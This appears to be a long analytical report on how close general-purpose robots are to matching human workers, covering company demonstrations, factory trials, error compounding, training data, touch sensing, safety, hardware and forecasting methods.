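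Figure ran the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. But the company also released about four hours of video, described in 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In one clip the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half, and in another it took more than five minutes to fold four towels. The test is good evidence that these skills can transfer between homes, although the robot failed almost half the time at tasks Figure chose.

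Physical Intelligence tested transfer in other ways in April. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes about as well as the company's earlier models, each specialised in one of those jobs. The company also ran the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as putting things away and wiping up spills.

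They then had the model fold T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which nobody had collected folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Ten people with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience did about as well on their first try with the same arms.

The model's results with an air fryer are harder to interpret. It loaded a sweet potato into one 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time with step-by-step instructions from a person, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The company presents this as a new task assembled from familiar skills, but The Decoder points out that the training data included a very similar task, in which a robot arm opened an air fryer drawer and placed a bottle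 inside. The effect of the instructions may matter more for a forecast than whether the task was new. Ai and colleagues used records of such coaching to train a version that gave itself the instructions, and it did nearly as well as with a live coach. If that works widely, an employee could teach a robot a job by talking it through the steps.

These results change the picture for six of Epoch's tasks:

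- **Laundry:** Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's model to fold washing at a San Francisco laundry, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*. This fits Epoch's description of a pilot.
- **Tidying:** Figure's 30 homes provide stronger evidence of transfer than existed in February. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the company also shows two robots resetting a bedroom together in under two minutes.
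- **Parcels:** Helix 02, Figure's previous model, ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, according to Infobae. That is far longer than the one-hour video, but the model depended on data from the places where it worked.
- **Trash:** π0.7 can replace the bag in a bin, which covers some of what was missing. Epoch's task also requires the robot to carry the bag outside.
- **Kitchens:** π0.7 can clean up spills in unfamiliar kitchens, which is one part of the full job.
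- **Cooking:** the same model peels carrots and slices a whole zucchini, preparation that people had done for the earlier grilling robot. A complete recipe is still a much longer job.

Companies produced nearly all of this evidence about their own robots. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a worse result from Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That can be consistent with Figure's 56% success rate, because Figure selected three tasks and trained its robot for each.

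Independent testing is scarce partly because it is expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that a tester needs real robots or a large simulation, and that someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, for example by putting towels back in a basket. One response is RoboArena, which ranks robot models using volunteers' pairwise comparisons, much as chess players are ranked by their games. Some teams tried to game it by volunteering as judges and then leaving many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. Even without gaming, the ranking would show only which of two robots is better, and both might be too unreliable to employ.

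### Robots on factory lines

Reported success rates are much higher in factories than in homes, but the factory work is much narrower. In 2025, a Figure humanoid at BMW's South Carolina plant repeated one operation for about 1,250 hours, placing more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at an average of one every 50 seconds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes, and that carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons with human speed.

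The Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its humanoid robot succeeded in 90.2% of attempts at supplying special nuts on a car assembly line in March 2026. By July its success rate had reached 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). At 76 seconds per operation, or about 379 operations in an eight-hour shift, the robot would fail nearly eight times per shift and a person fewer than four. Xiaomi has not disclosed how often people had to intervene. On two newer tasks, sorting flexible panels and folding empty containers, the robot succeeded 90% of the time.

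In a year-long trial at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoids from Leju Robotics loaded more than 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Each loading cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. If the 1,000 hours cover the whole group, each robot worked less than two hours a week. The totals imply 60 parts an hour, so a 2% failure rate would mean 1.2 failures an hour. If a person took two and a half minutes to clear each one, the robot would need three minutes of help an hour, the most that the definition of a human-matching robot allows. It would meet that condition but fail those on speed and range of jobs.

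Some companies claim even higher reliability. Shanghai-based Agibot livestreamed its robots inspecting and moving products in a factory over six days. They completed more than 60,000 tasks in 64 hours with a 99.99% success rate, according to Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a company's claim that another robot, the G2, did 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. On a seat-belt line, a G2 tapped holes in a part in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker.

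A robot's reported success rate may apply only to a narrow task. Xinhua reports that Aitu's robots in clothing factories separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, but only for one type of product and one type of fabric. The company's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says humanoids are "still at the learning stage" and cannot run an entire production flow without people. Robots with such limits may still save a factory money. This evidence supports a forecast of more factory automation, which the total factor productivity trend in an official forecast already partly includes. It gives much less support to a forecast of general-purpose robots that match human workers.

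### How small errors add up

The arithmetic behind the earlier laundry basket applies to any job with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of finishing the job = *p*ⁿ

| Success per step | Job of 20 steps | Job of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
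| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A robot would need to succeed at about 99.95% of its steps to finish 99% of its 20-step jobs. By the same arithmetic, if Figure's robot fully tidied 56% of living rooms with 14 toys each, it would be getting each toy into the basket about 96% of the time. This example is only illustrative, since the 56% covers all three household tasks together, but it shows how a robot can look skilled in a short clip and still leave nearly half its jobs unfinished.

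The formula assumes that failures are independent, which may not be true in practice. Suppose a robot never fails in nine homes out of ten, but fails at half its steps in the tenth because of the lighting. Its average success rate is still 95% per step, yet it finishes a 20-step job in about 90% of homes. A company could build a business serving the nine homes if it could identify the tenth in advance, which is a reason to ask for results home by home.

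Recovering from failures makes a larger difference. In one of Figure's videos, the robot fails to grasp the last item on the floor, changes its angle and tries again. If a robot notices every failure and can retry once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and it finishes 95% of its 20-step jobs. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, don't allow a second attempt. If only half the failures allow a retry, the robot finishes about 59% of its jobs.

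A person can also help a robot finish a job. If the robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, a 20-step job contains one failure on average. If the job takes an hour and a remote operator needs three minutes to fix each failure, the robot stays within the limit of three minutes an hour, although it would finish only 36% of its jobs alone. This requires that the operator be available quickly and that the mistake can still be fixed. Cooking is difficult partly because some mistakes, such as burning the onions, can't be undone.

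### How to read a demonstration

A forecaster who sees an impressive new robot video can ask six questions about it.

1. Was the robot autonomous? A person may have been teleoperating it or telling it each step. With the air fryer, spoken guidance made the difference between 5% and 95%. A vehicle can also have nobody aboard and still have somebody watching remotely.
2. Was the video uncut? An edited clip can leave out failed attempts and the time people spent preparing the scene again. An hour of continuous footage or a livestream is much better evidence.
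3. Did it play at real speed? Companies often accelerate their footage, by up to ten times in some of the bedroom videos that Rivière and Denain reviewed. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) labels its clips, including one of a wheel loader at double speed.
4. How many times did the robot do it? After *n* attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Twenty perfect attempts are therefore compatible with a robot that fails 15% of the time. The G2's 2,283 would bring the limit down to about 0.13%, for that task under those conditions.
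5. Was the place new, and were the objects? "Zero-shot" in Figure's test meant new homes and belongings but familiar tasks. A robot that can make any bed may not know how to change a nappy.
6. How often did a person step in? The count should include remote help, repairs and anyone who put objects back within reach. A success rate that counts rescued attempts as successes hides this cost.

The last question already matters in practice to households. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid robot that it says will arrive with basic autonomy. Salvador reports that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise the robot during unfamiliar or complicated chores.

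## Why physical skill lags behind: training, data and hardware

Engineers train a robot foundation model on broad data, then adapt it to control robots on particular tasks. The approach comes from language models, which improved greatly as companies trained them on more text. But the internet has no comparable supply of data on robot movements, and even a well-trained model needs hands, motors and batteries capable of the task.

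### From camera image to movement

π0.7, the Physical Intelligence model that folded shirts with unfamiliar arms, is a useful example because Ai and colleagues describe its design in detail. It has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose someone asks a robot running it to clean a kitchen.

1. **The robot takes pictures.** It has a camera at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. The model receives these images, up to six earlier frames from each camera, and the positions of the robot's joints.
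2. **Software breaks the request into steps.** A planning model turns "clean the kitchen" into short instructions such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can add a picture of the scene as it should look a few seconds later. The picture supplies details that the words leave out, such as where to grip the handle.
3. **A vision-language model interprets all this.** This part has four billion parameters and started as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. The robot therefore doesn't have to learn from its own experience what a fridge is.
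4. **An action module chooses the movements.** This smaller network, with 860 million parameters, uses the larger one's output to produce the next 50 movement commands. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds.
5. **The robot moves and looks again.** On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a plan based on newer images. It therefore replans two or three times a second, while a simple controller adjusts the joints 50 times a second.

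This division of labour avoids the delay that stopped ordinary language models from balancing a simulated humanoid. The small action module is fast, and training prepares it for delays of up to 0.24 seconds between a picture and the movement that follows.

In training, the model is given a recorded moment and predicts the movements that came next, much as a language model predicts the next word. This becomes difficult when operators did the same task in different ways. If half of them reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averaged their movements would knock the cup over.

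Physical Intelligence reduces this problem by labelling each recording with its speed, its quality from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the company always prompts the model for quality five and no mistakes. To test the labels, the company trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its laundry recordings, and on all of them. Without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make a model worse, but with labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. This is a company result on one task, but it suggests that developers can use recordings they would once have thrown away.

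### What each kind of training data lacks

Developers draw on four main sources of data.

| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images matched to exact robot movements | Low cost, natural speed and most of the sense of touch |
| Video of people | A huge variety of places, objects and jobs | Robot commands and forces, and often depth |
| Simulation | Cheap practice on thousands of virtual robots at once | Accurate friction and soft materials |
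| The robot's own practice | Real mistakes and recoveries | A supply of robots already good enough to practise |

Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data, but collecting it is slow. Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) reports that Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to record 130,000 movement sequences for its 2022 RT-1 model. It also cites an industry estimate that an hour of such data cost about $340 in early 2024 and $118 by March 2026. Operators work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands, because they feel little of what it touches and see the scene after a delay.

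Video of people is much cheaper to film. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that Micro1, a Californian company, pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to record their chores with head-mounted cameras. They send in more than 160,000 hours a month. The founder of another data company told Yang that only about half of the footage he receives is usable. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) put the cost of preparing footage at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for filming it.

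A robot cannot simply copy the people in these videos, because its arms are not the same length as a person's and its gripper may have only two fingers. Equipment that tracks people's heads and hands makes the movements easier to translate to a robot, and NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of recordings made this way. O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that the recordings still lack data on joint forces and touch.

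Simulation works well for walking, flying and even backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, where the result depends on tiny changes in contact and friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task repeatedly and the training process strengthens whatever leads to success. Its main advantage over copying is that the robot can become better than its teachers. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on attempts by earlier models, some of which had practised this way on real robots. When they left out all of these attempts, π0.7 did worse on every task they compared, mostly because it completed fewer jobs per hour. However, practice takes robot time, and someone has to reset the task after each attempt, for example by unfolding a shirt. A robot that almost never succeeds also gets little useful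 feedback, so developers usually begin with human examples.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known estimate of the shortage of robot training data. According to *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest reported set of teleoperation data contained about one year of recordings, which a fleet of robots had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, collecting as much data for robots as there is for chatbots would take 100,000 years.

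The calculation is in hours, and a year of continuous recording is 8,760 hours. The table shows some newer collections on the same scale.

| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | about 8,800 | 1 |
| Generalist AI, for its GEN-0 model (2025) | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist AI, for its GEN-1 model (April 2026) | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| Build AI, factory video (April 2026) | 1,000,000 | 114 |
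| Goldberg's target | 876,000,000 | 100,000 |

The Build AI figure comes from a press release by Unidata, which sells a rival recording system. If all these hours were equally useful, the largest collection would now be about 900 times too small, compared with 100,000 times in 2025.

Goldberg's assumption of a constant collection rate has therefore already failed. Micro1 alone gathers about 1.9 million hours a year. At that rate it would reach his target in about 460 years, but if it doubled its output every year, it would take just under nine. Discarding half of the footage would add only one year, because each year's output would roughly match the total from all earlier years. In the ninth year, however, the company would need about 220,000 people recording full time. Collecting all the hours by teleoperation, at $118 an hour, would cost around $103 billion, about 17 times the $6 billion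 that Tech Times says investors put into humanoid robots in 2025.

Goldberg's target is less certain than the arithmetic, because nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A model like π0.7 already has a language model's knowledge of objects and instructions, so it needs robot data mainly to learn movement. On the other hand, Micro1's head of robotics data told Yang that robots probably need "billions of hours", which is more than Goldberg's target. He sells such data, and Yang's report describes no experiment that supports the number.

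Goldberg also assumed that the data must combine video with robot commands. The strongest evidence against this comes from Generalist AI, a US company that trained its GEN-1 model on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data. Engineers then gave the model about one hour of robot data for each new task. The company compared GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version that had no broad training.

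| Task | No broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and could work faster than the people who had demonstrated the task. These are the company's own results on tasks it selected, and it says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Its video of 100 phones packed in a row is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Even so, the comparison shows that data from human hands can greatly reduce the robot data needed for a new job, but not that the robot could do the job without that extra hour of robot data.

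Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually but doesn't think anyone should wait for a vast dataset. He recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as calculating an arm's path from geometry, to build robots that earn money now. Engineers can test each conventionally engineered part separately and replace it when it fails. The robots collect data as they work, which helps them learn related skills. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, and used it to move from sorting to stacking. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help.

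The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether this route or mass data collection is the future of the field. The two can work together, but they suggest different forecasts. Conventional engineering can make a robot dependable at one job sooner, but each additional job takes more of engineers' time. If robots spread one job at a time, the resulting economic growth would look much more like the growth from ordinary automation than the growth from a sudden supply of manufactured workers.

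### What more data buys

A scaling law describes how a model improves as its data, size or computing power grows. Many take the form of a power law:

error = *a* × *D*⁻ᵇ

Here *D* is the amount of data, and *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. If *b* is 0.5, ten times as much data reduces the error by about 68%. If *b* is 0.1, the same increase reduces it by only about 21%, so progress can be predictable and still very slow.

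Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", that the error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Models with around a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving.

Several experiments from 2026 measured what robots could do as well as how accurately the models predicted movements:

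- *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings from real robots. Success rates on 25 tasks rose throughout, and the pattern was similar on three types of robot.
- *EgoScale* (2026) used 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. Prediction error fell by a nearly constant amount each time the data doubled, and the real robot's performance improved with it. EconoTimes notes that the training also included matched demonstrations by people and robots, so video was not enough by itself.
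- *UniWAM* (2026) added human video to equal amounts of robot data, from 250 to 5,000 hours. The video began to help at about 1,000 hours, and the benefit then grew.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) gives the most useful numbers for a forecaster because it tested skills outside the training data. The success rate was 17.1% with 300 hours of training data, 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. Over the whole range, it rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If that continued, reaching 90% would take about 75 million hours. But between 5,000 and 30,000 hours, it rose by about 22 points per tenfold increase, and at that pace 4 million hours would be enough. At its current rate, Micro1 would collect 4 million hours of household video in about two years and 75 million in almost 40, though these estimates assume that its video is as useful as the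 data in the study.

Neither projection is reliable. The researchers did not hold computing power constant, so some of the gain may have come from longer training, and success rates cannot rise in a straight line forever. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 20, which suggests that the existing curves are of little use for predicting a date.

The same study offers better evidence of skills passing from one robot to another. The researchers had very little data for one of their robots, including less than two hours for each of six groups of skills. With 300 hours of training data in total, the robot failed completely at five of the six. With 30,000 hours, it had some success in all five, though only 20% and 17% in two of them. A more striking example came when Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded shirts with industrial arms. In the original demonstrations, people tilted the gripper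 to hold the cloth, but the model used a vertical grip that suited the larger arms better. If this works widely, companies can record skills on cheap, light robots and use those skills on expensive ones, without needing a separate dataset for each new robot design.

*Physical AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law. However, it finds no universal values for *b* and no dependable link between prediction error and success on a real task. A small average error can hide one bad movement just as the gripper closes.

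Data also has to make robots more precise, which is a separate problem from coping with new rooms and objects. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that most scaling research has concentrated on variety, and that a robot can cope with many new places while remaining clumsy. A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps has to cut its failures a hundredfold, to a 99.95% success rate, to complete 20-step jobs dependably. If failures fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent *b* of 0.5, that would take 10,000 times as much data. Practice on the task itself and the ability to notice and correct mistakes are likely to be much more efficient ways to reach that success rate.

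These laws also describe robots before deployment. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that the laws do not measure how well a deployed robot turns new experience into lasting skills. An employee usually needs less help after a month than on the first day, but forecasters have little evidence about whether robots improve in the same way.

### Brooks's argument about touch

More data may not help if it is the wrong kind. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video and teleoperation leave out the information human dexterity depends on. He builds wheeled warehouse robots and so competes with some of the companies he criticises, but his argument doesn't depend on their motives.

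He points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from enormous datasets, but engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, process sound using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. People have long had technologies for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and words, but they have no equivalent for touch, so a learning system has no good record of what a hand feels.

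That record would have to be very detailed. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Separate sensors in the muscles and tendons detect force and stretch. In a laboratory film that Brooks describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

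The film also supports a reply to Brooks, because she does eventually light the match. She manages with her eyes and the remaining feeling in her hand, though it takes her longer. Lack of touch may likewise make robots slower without preventing them from doing the work. Brooks rejects this interpretation. When a reader asked whether slow robots could still be useful, he said his argument was not about speed, and that robots would not learn the tasks at all with current methods.

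Some evidence since then counts against such a strong claim. The robot that turned a key in Holson's challenges relied only on cameras. A wrist camera can show cloth stretching or a key stopping, which gives the robot some of the information it would otherwise get from touch.

A robot cannot rely on vision when its hand blocks the view. Brooks gives the example of reaching into a bag, recognising several objects without looking and taking out the right one. Workers do similar things when they tighten a bolt behind a panel or support a patient who is starting to slip. A robot could hardly count as matching humans if it could not do jobs of this kind. Brooks's argument is therefore much stronger against human-matching robots than against useful ones.

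Robots could also acquire a sense of touch. Brooks himself praises an MIT system in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and moves both together. Sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record the contact, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Unidata is testing gloves with sensors for its own recordings. But McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* says that touch sensors have made promising advances but are not yet ready for industrial use. Even with good sensors, companies would have to collect much of their data again if touch proves essential, because a million hours of existing factory video contain no touch measurements.

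### Walking robots near people

Brooks's second objection is that walking humanoids can be dangerous to people nearby. Most stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. If a correction fails, the legs may already be moving fast and can hit someone. He advises staying at least three metres from a walking full-size humanoid.

Humanoid robots quickly become more dangerous as they get bigger, though small ones seem safe. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, because its width and depth also double. Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. If it falls, it releases 16 times as much energy, because eight times the weight drops from twice the height.

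Makers can make robots lighter or keep people away from them. McKinsey reports that Boston Dynamics' Atlas went from about 150 kilograms to 82, which is still heavy enough to injure someone. Under Brooks's essay, a commenter apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, defended fencing robots off as normal industrial practice. The commenter also described a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. Brooks was unconvinced. Fenced robots can do valuable work in a warehouse, but not in a care home.

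The simplest way to avoid the safety problem of walking robots is to use wheels. A general-purpose robot doesn't need legs, and the mobile robots that Physical Intelligence used to test π0.7 have arms on a rolling base. A wheeled robot with a low centre of gravity can stop without having to balance, although its arms still need limits on force. Safety therefore delays walking humanoids more than robots in general. But wheeled robots can't climb ladders or ordinary staircases, which excludes them from many homes and building sites.

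### Hands, motors and batteries

One way to separate hardware limits from software limits is to have a skilled person control the robot. If the person can do the job through the robot's body, better software could in principle do it too. π0.7 already matched expert operators at folding shirts with industrial arms, so any further improvement on that task would have to come from practice or better equipment. This method is imperfect because operators cannot feel what the robot touches, and a model can learn to move faster than they do.

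Hands are the most obvious weakness. According to McKinsey, a human hand and wrist can move in up to 27 independent ways, compared with 21 for an advanced humanoid hand from Sanctuary AI. Strength and durability matter at least as much as the number of joints. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, forceful and long-lasting enough for industrial use, which is why factories still mostly use two-fingered grippers and suction cups.

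Good software lets a robot do a surprising amount with a simple gripper. Every arm in the π0.7 experiments had one, including those that folded laundry and made espresso. But a gripper that can fold a shirt may have too few fingers to use scissors or turn a screw between them, and training can't change that.

Actuators are the motors and other devices that move a robot's joints. Stiff ones are precise and strong, but ones that give way under force are safer around people and fragile objects. McKinsey considers the second kind, like touch sensors, promising but not yet ready for industry. Costs are also unlikely to fall as they have for computer chips, because a robot that lifts a 20-kilogram box needs parts strong enough to hold it, however good its software is. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), thinks that today's machines may be about four times larger than necessary and that prices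 might eventually fall by the same factor.

Batteries limit how long mobile robots can work each day, whereas an arm fixed beside a conveyor belt can plug into the wall. The best humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, and heavy lifting shortens that. If a robot works for three hours and then charges for one and a half, it can work 16 hours a day rather than the 20 assumed earlier. It must then reach 50% of human speed, instead of 40%, to match a person's eight-hour shift. Swappable batteries would recover the lost hours, but the owner would need spares and a way to swap them.

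Durability varies widely between parts. Elite Robots (2026), the manufacturer that supplied arms for the GEN-1 work, claims an average of 100,000 hours between failures, or more than 11 years of continuous use. That figure is for a conventional industrial arm, a product refined over decades. Humanoids have many more moving parts, and McKinsey estimates that each repair can cost up to $1,000, not counting lost work.

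Hardware also takes longer to test than software. A company can send an improved model to all its robots in a day, but to show that a new hand survives 5,000 hours of work, it has to run the hand nonstop for about seven months. If a finger fails in the sixth month, the company has to redesign the hand and repeat the test.

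## Judging how soon the gap could close

A forecaster can estimate when human-matching robots will arrive by extending a trend in robot performance, by looking at how long similar machines took to develop, or by asking whether AI could speed up the research. The three methods give dates decades apart. Arrival here means that a robot meeting the earlier definition is on sale, even if factories have built only a few.

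### Extending a trend

AI forecasters often extend trends in past measurements. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that this method probably has a better record than intuition alone. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) cautions that the trends depend heavily on what is easy to measure. Robots have no series of measurements comparable to the several years available for software.

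Ideally, a forecaster would have yearly measurements of how often robots succeed, how long a job they can finish and how well their skills transfer to new places. The grades that Rivière and Denain gave to 14 tasks could become such a series if repeated, but one round doesn't show how fast robots are improving. Figure's test in 30 homes is also a single measurement.

A robot's success rate on one task can improve very fast. Between March and July 2026, the failure rate of Xiaomi's robot on its nut-supplying task fell from 9.8% to 2%, halving about every eight weeks. But on two newer tasks, the robot still failed 10% of the time. The first trend measures how fast engineers can perfect one operation, and a robot that matched human capabilities would need to perform thousands of them.

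*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a general trend line. It tested how well nine AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of them specialised for robotics, could directly control a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing three objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, graded the footage of every attempt and gave partial credit, such as 25% for getting the first object into the safe. Among models released from July to October 2026, the best average score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36 to 60 days).

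The interval covers only the noise in the trials. A more basic problem is that the series is about three months long and the doubling can't continue. One more doubling would take the best score from 48.4% to 97% within two months, and it couldn't double again after that. Even a perfect score would cover only six tabletop tasks. Partial credit also hides how rarely the robot finished. When it had to stand two bottles upright, it stood one up in 6 of 180 attempts and never managed both.

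*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, shows that general AI models are getting better at controlling robots. The tests by Berman and colleagues were too early to show this fully. The survey collects many results from the two months after GPT-6 Astra's release. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks, a model from the previous generation scored 0.88%. Astra scored 22.48% with the same controls, higher than all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. It also beat specialised models on several other narrow sets of tasks, but completed only 19% and 23% of the tasks in two broader sets.

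Some of these scores would be lower outside a simulation, because simulations often pause while the model thinks. On one set of difficult routes, eight models finished safely 19.8% of the time when the simulation paused while they thought and 0.7% when it kept running. With a real robot arm, AI agents spent about 30 minutes on tasks that a person does in 20 seconds. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a run in which Astra spent only 2 minutes and 40 seconds of its allotted hour moving the robot. These delays are shrinking quickly. Leet and colleagues found that the best rate rose from 12 to 54 completed steps an hour in 57 days, although the fastest model cost $4.51 per step.

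### Borrowing a doubling time from software

Forecasters don't have a long data series for robots, so they may be tempted to use one from software. METR (2026) found that the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Suppose robots can now do five-minute jobs in unfamiliar homes with a 50% success rate, and that a robot must manage an eight-hour shift to match a human. Job length would have to grow 96-fold, or double 6.6 times, which would take about three and a half years at METR's rate.

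But doubling times differ even among desk tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, found doubling times from 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. The table counts from the end of 2026 and uses METR's rate and the slowest of these, 387 days.

| Length of job robots can do now | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 387 days |
|---|---|---|
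| 5 minutes | Mid-2030 | End of 2033 |
| 1 minute | Late 2031 | Mid-2036 |

The dates cover most of the near term, but they are for a robot that finishes its shift only half the time. Every input used to estimate them was either taken from elsewhere or guessed.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the length of task AI can manage is growing at broadly similar rates across fields, including self-driving and computer use, though the data were noisy. However, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects that length to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Forecasters therefore can't calculate when the gap will close from the growth rate alone, because they also need to know the starting point.

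The growth rate may not carry over to robots, because it depends on how easily developers can run practice attempts and check the results. A program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times overnight while another program marks the answers. A robot practises far more slowly because people have to reset the task after each attempt.

### How long driverless cars took

Driverless cars are probably the closest precedent, because they are robots that work among the public. The early dates below come from Brooks's August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. The ride figures come from Mathews (2024), *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The latest fleet count comes from FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid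 ride figure*, which takes it from safety recall filings.

| Date | Event | Years since 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Ernst Dickmanns shows a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich | 0 |
| 2007 | Driverless cars compete in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest | 20 |
| 2012 | Brooks rides in a Google test car on a California highway | 25 |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix | 33 |
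| August 2024 | Waymo provides 100,000 paid rides a week | 37 |
| March 2026 | Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week | 39 |
| November 2026 | Waymo has 4,488 vehicles | 39 |

Waymo's cars now seem to be safer than human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than a human benchmark over 270 million miles, though this is the company's own analysis. The cars still need human support. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks lists customer agents, remote staff who send the cars instructions, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

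The average amount of help robots need can also hide dangerous peaks in demand. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Many sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and the delays added to the traffic jams. An operator who can normally cover 20 robots would have the same problem if a power cut or software fault made all 20 need help at once.

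The fleet is growing fast but remains small. It has more than doubled since August 2025, when it had about 1,800 vehicles according to estimates Brooks cites, but there is still only about one of these vehicles for every 58,000 of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. These empty miles raise the cost of each ride, even when the cars drive extremely well.

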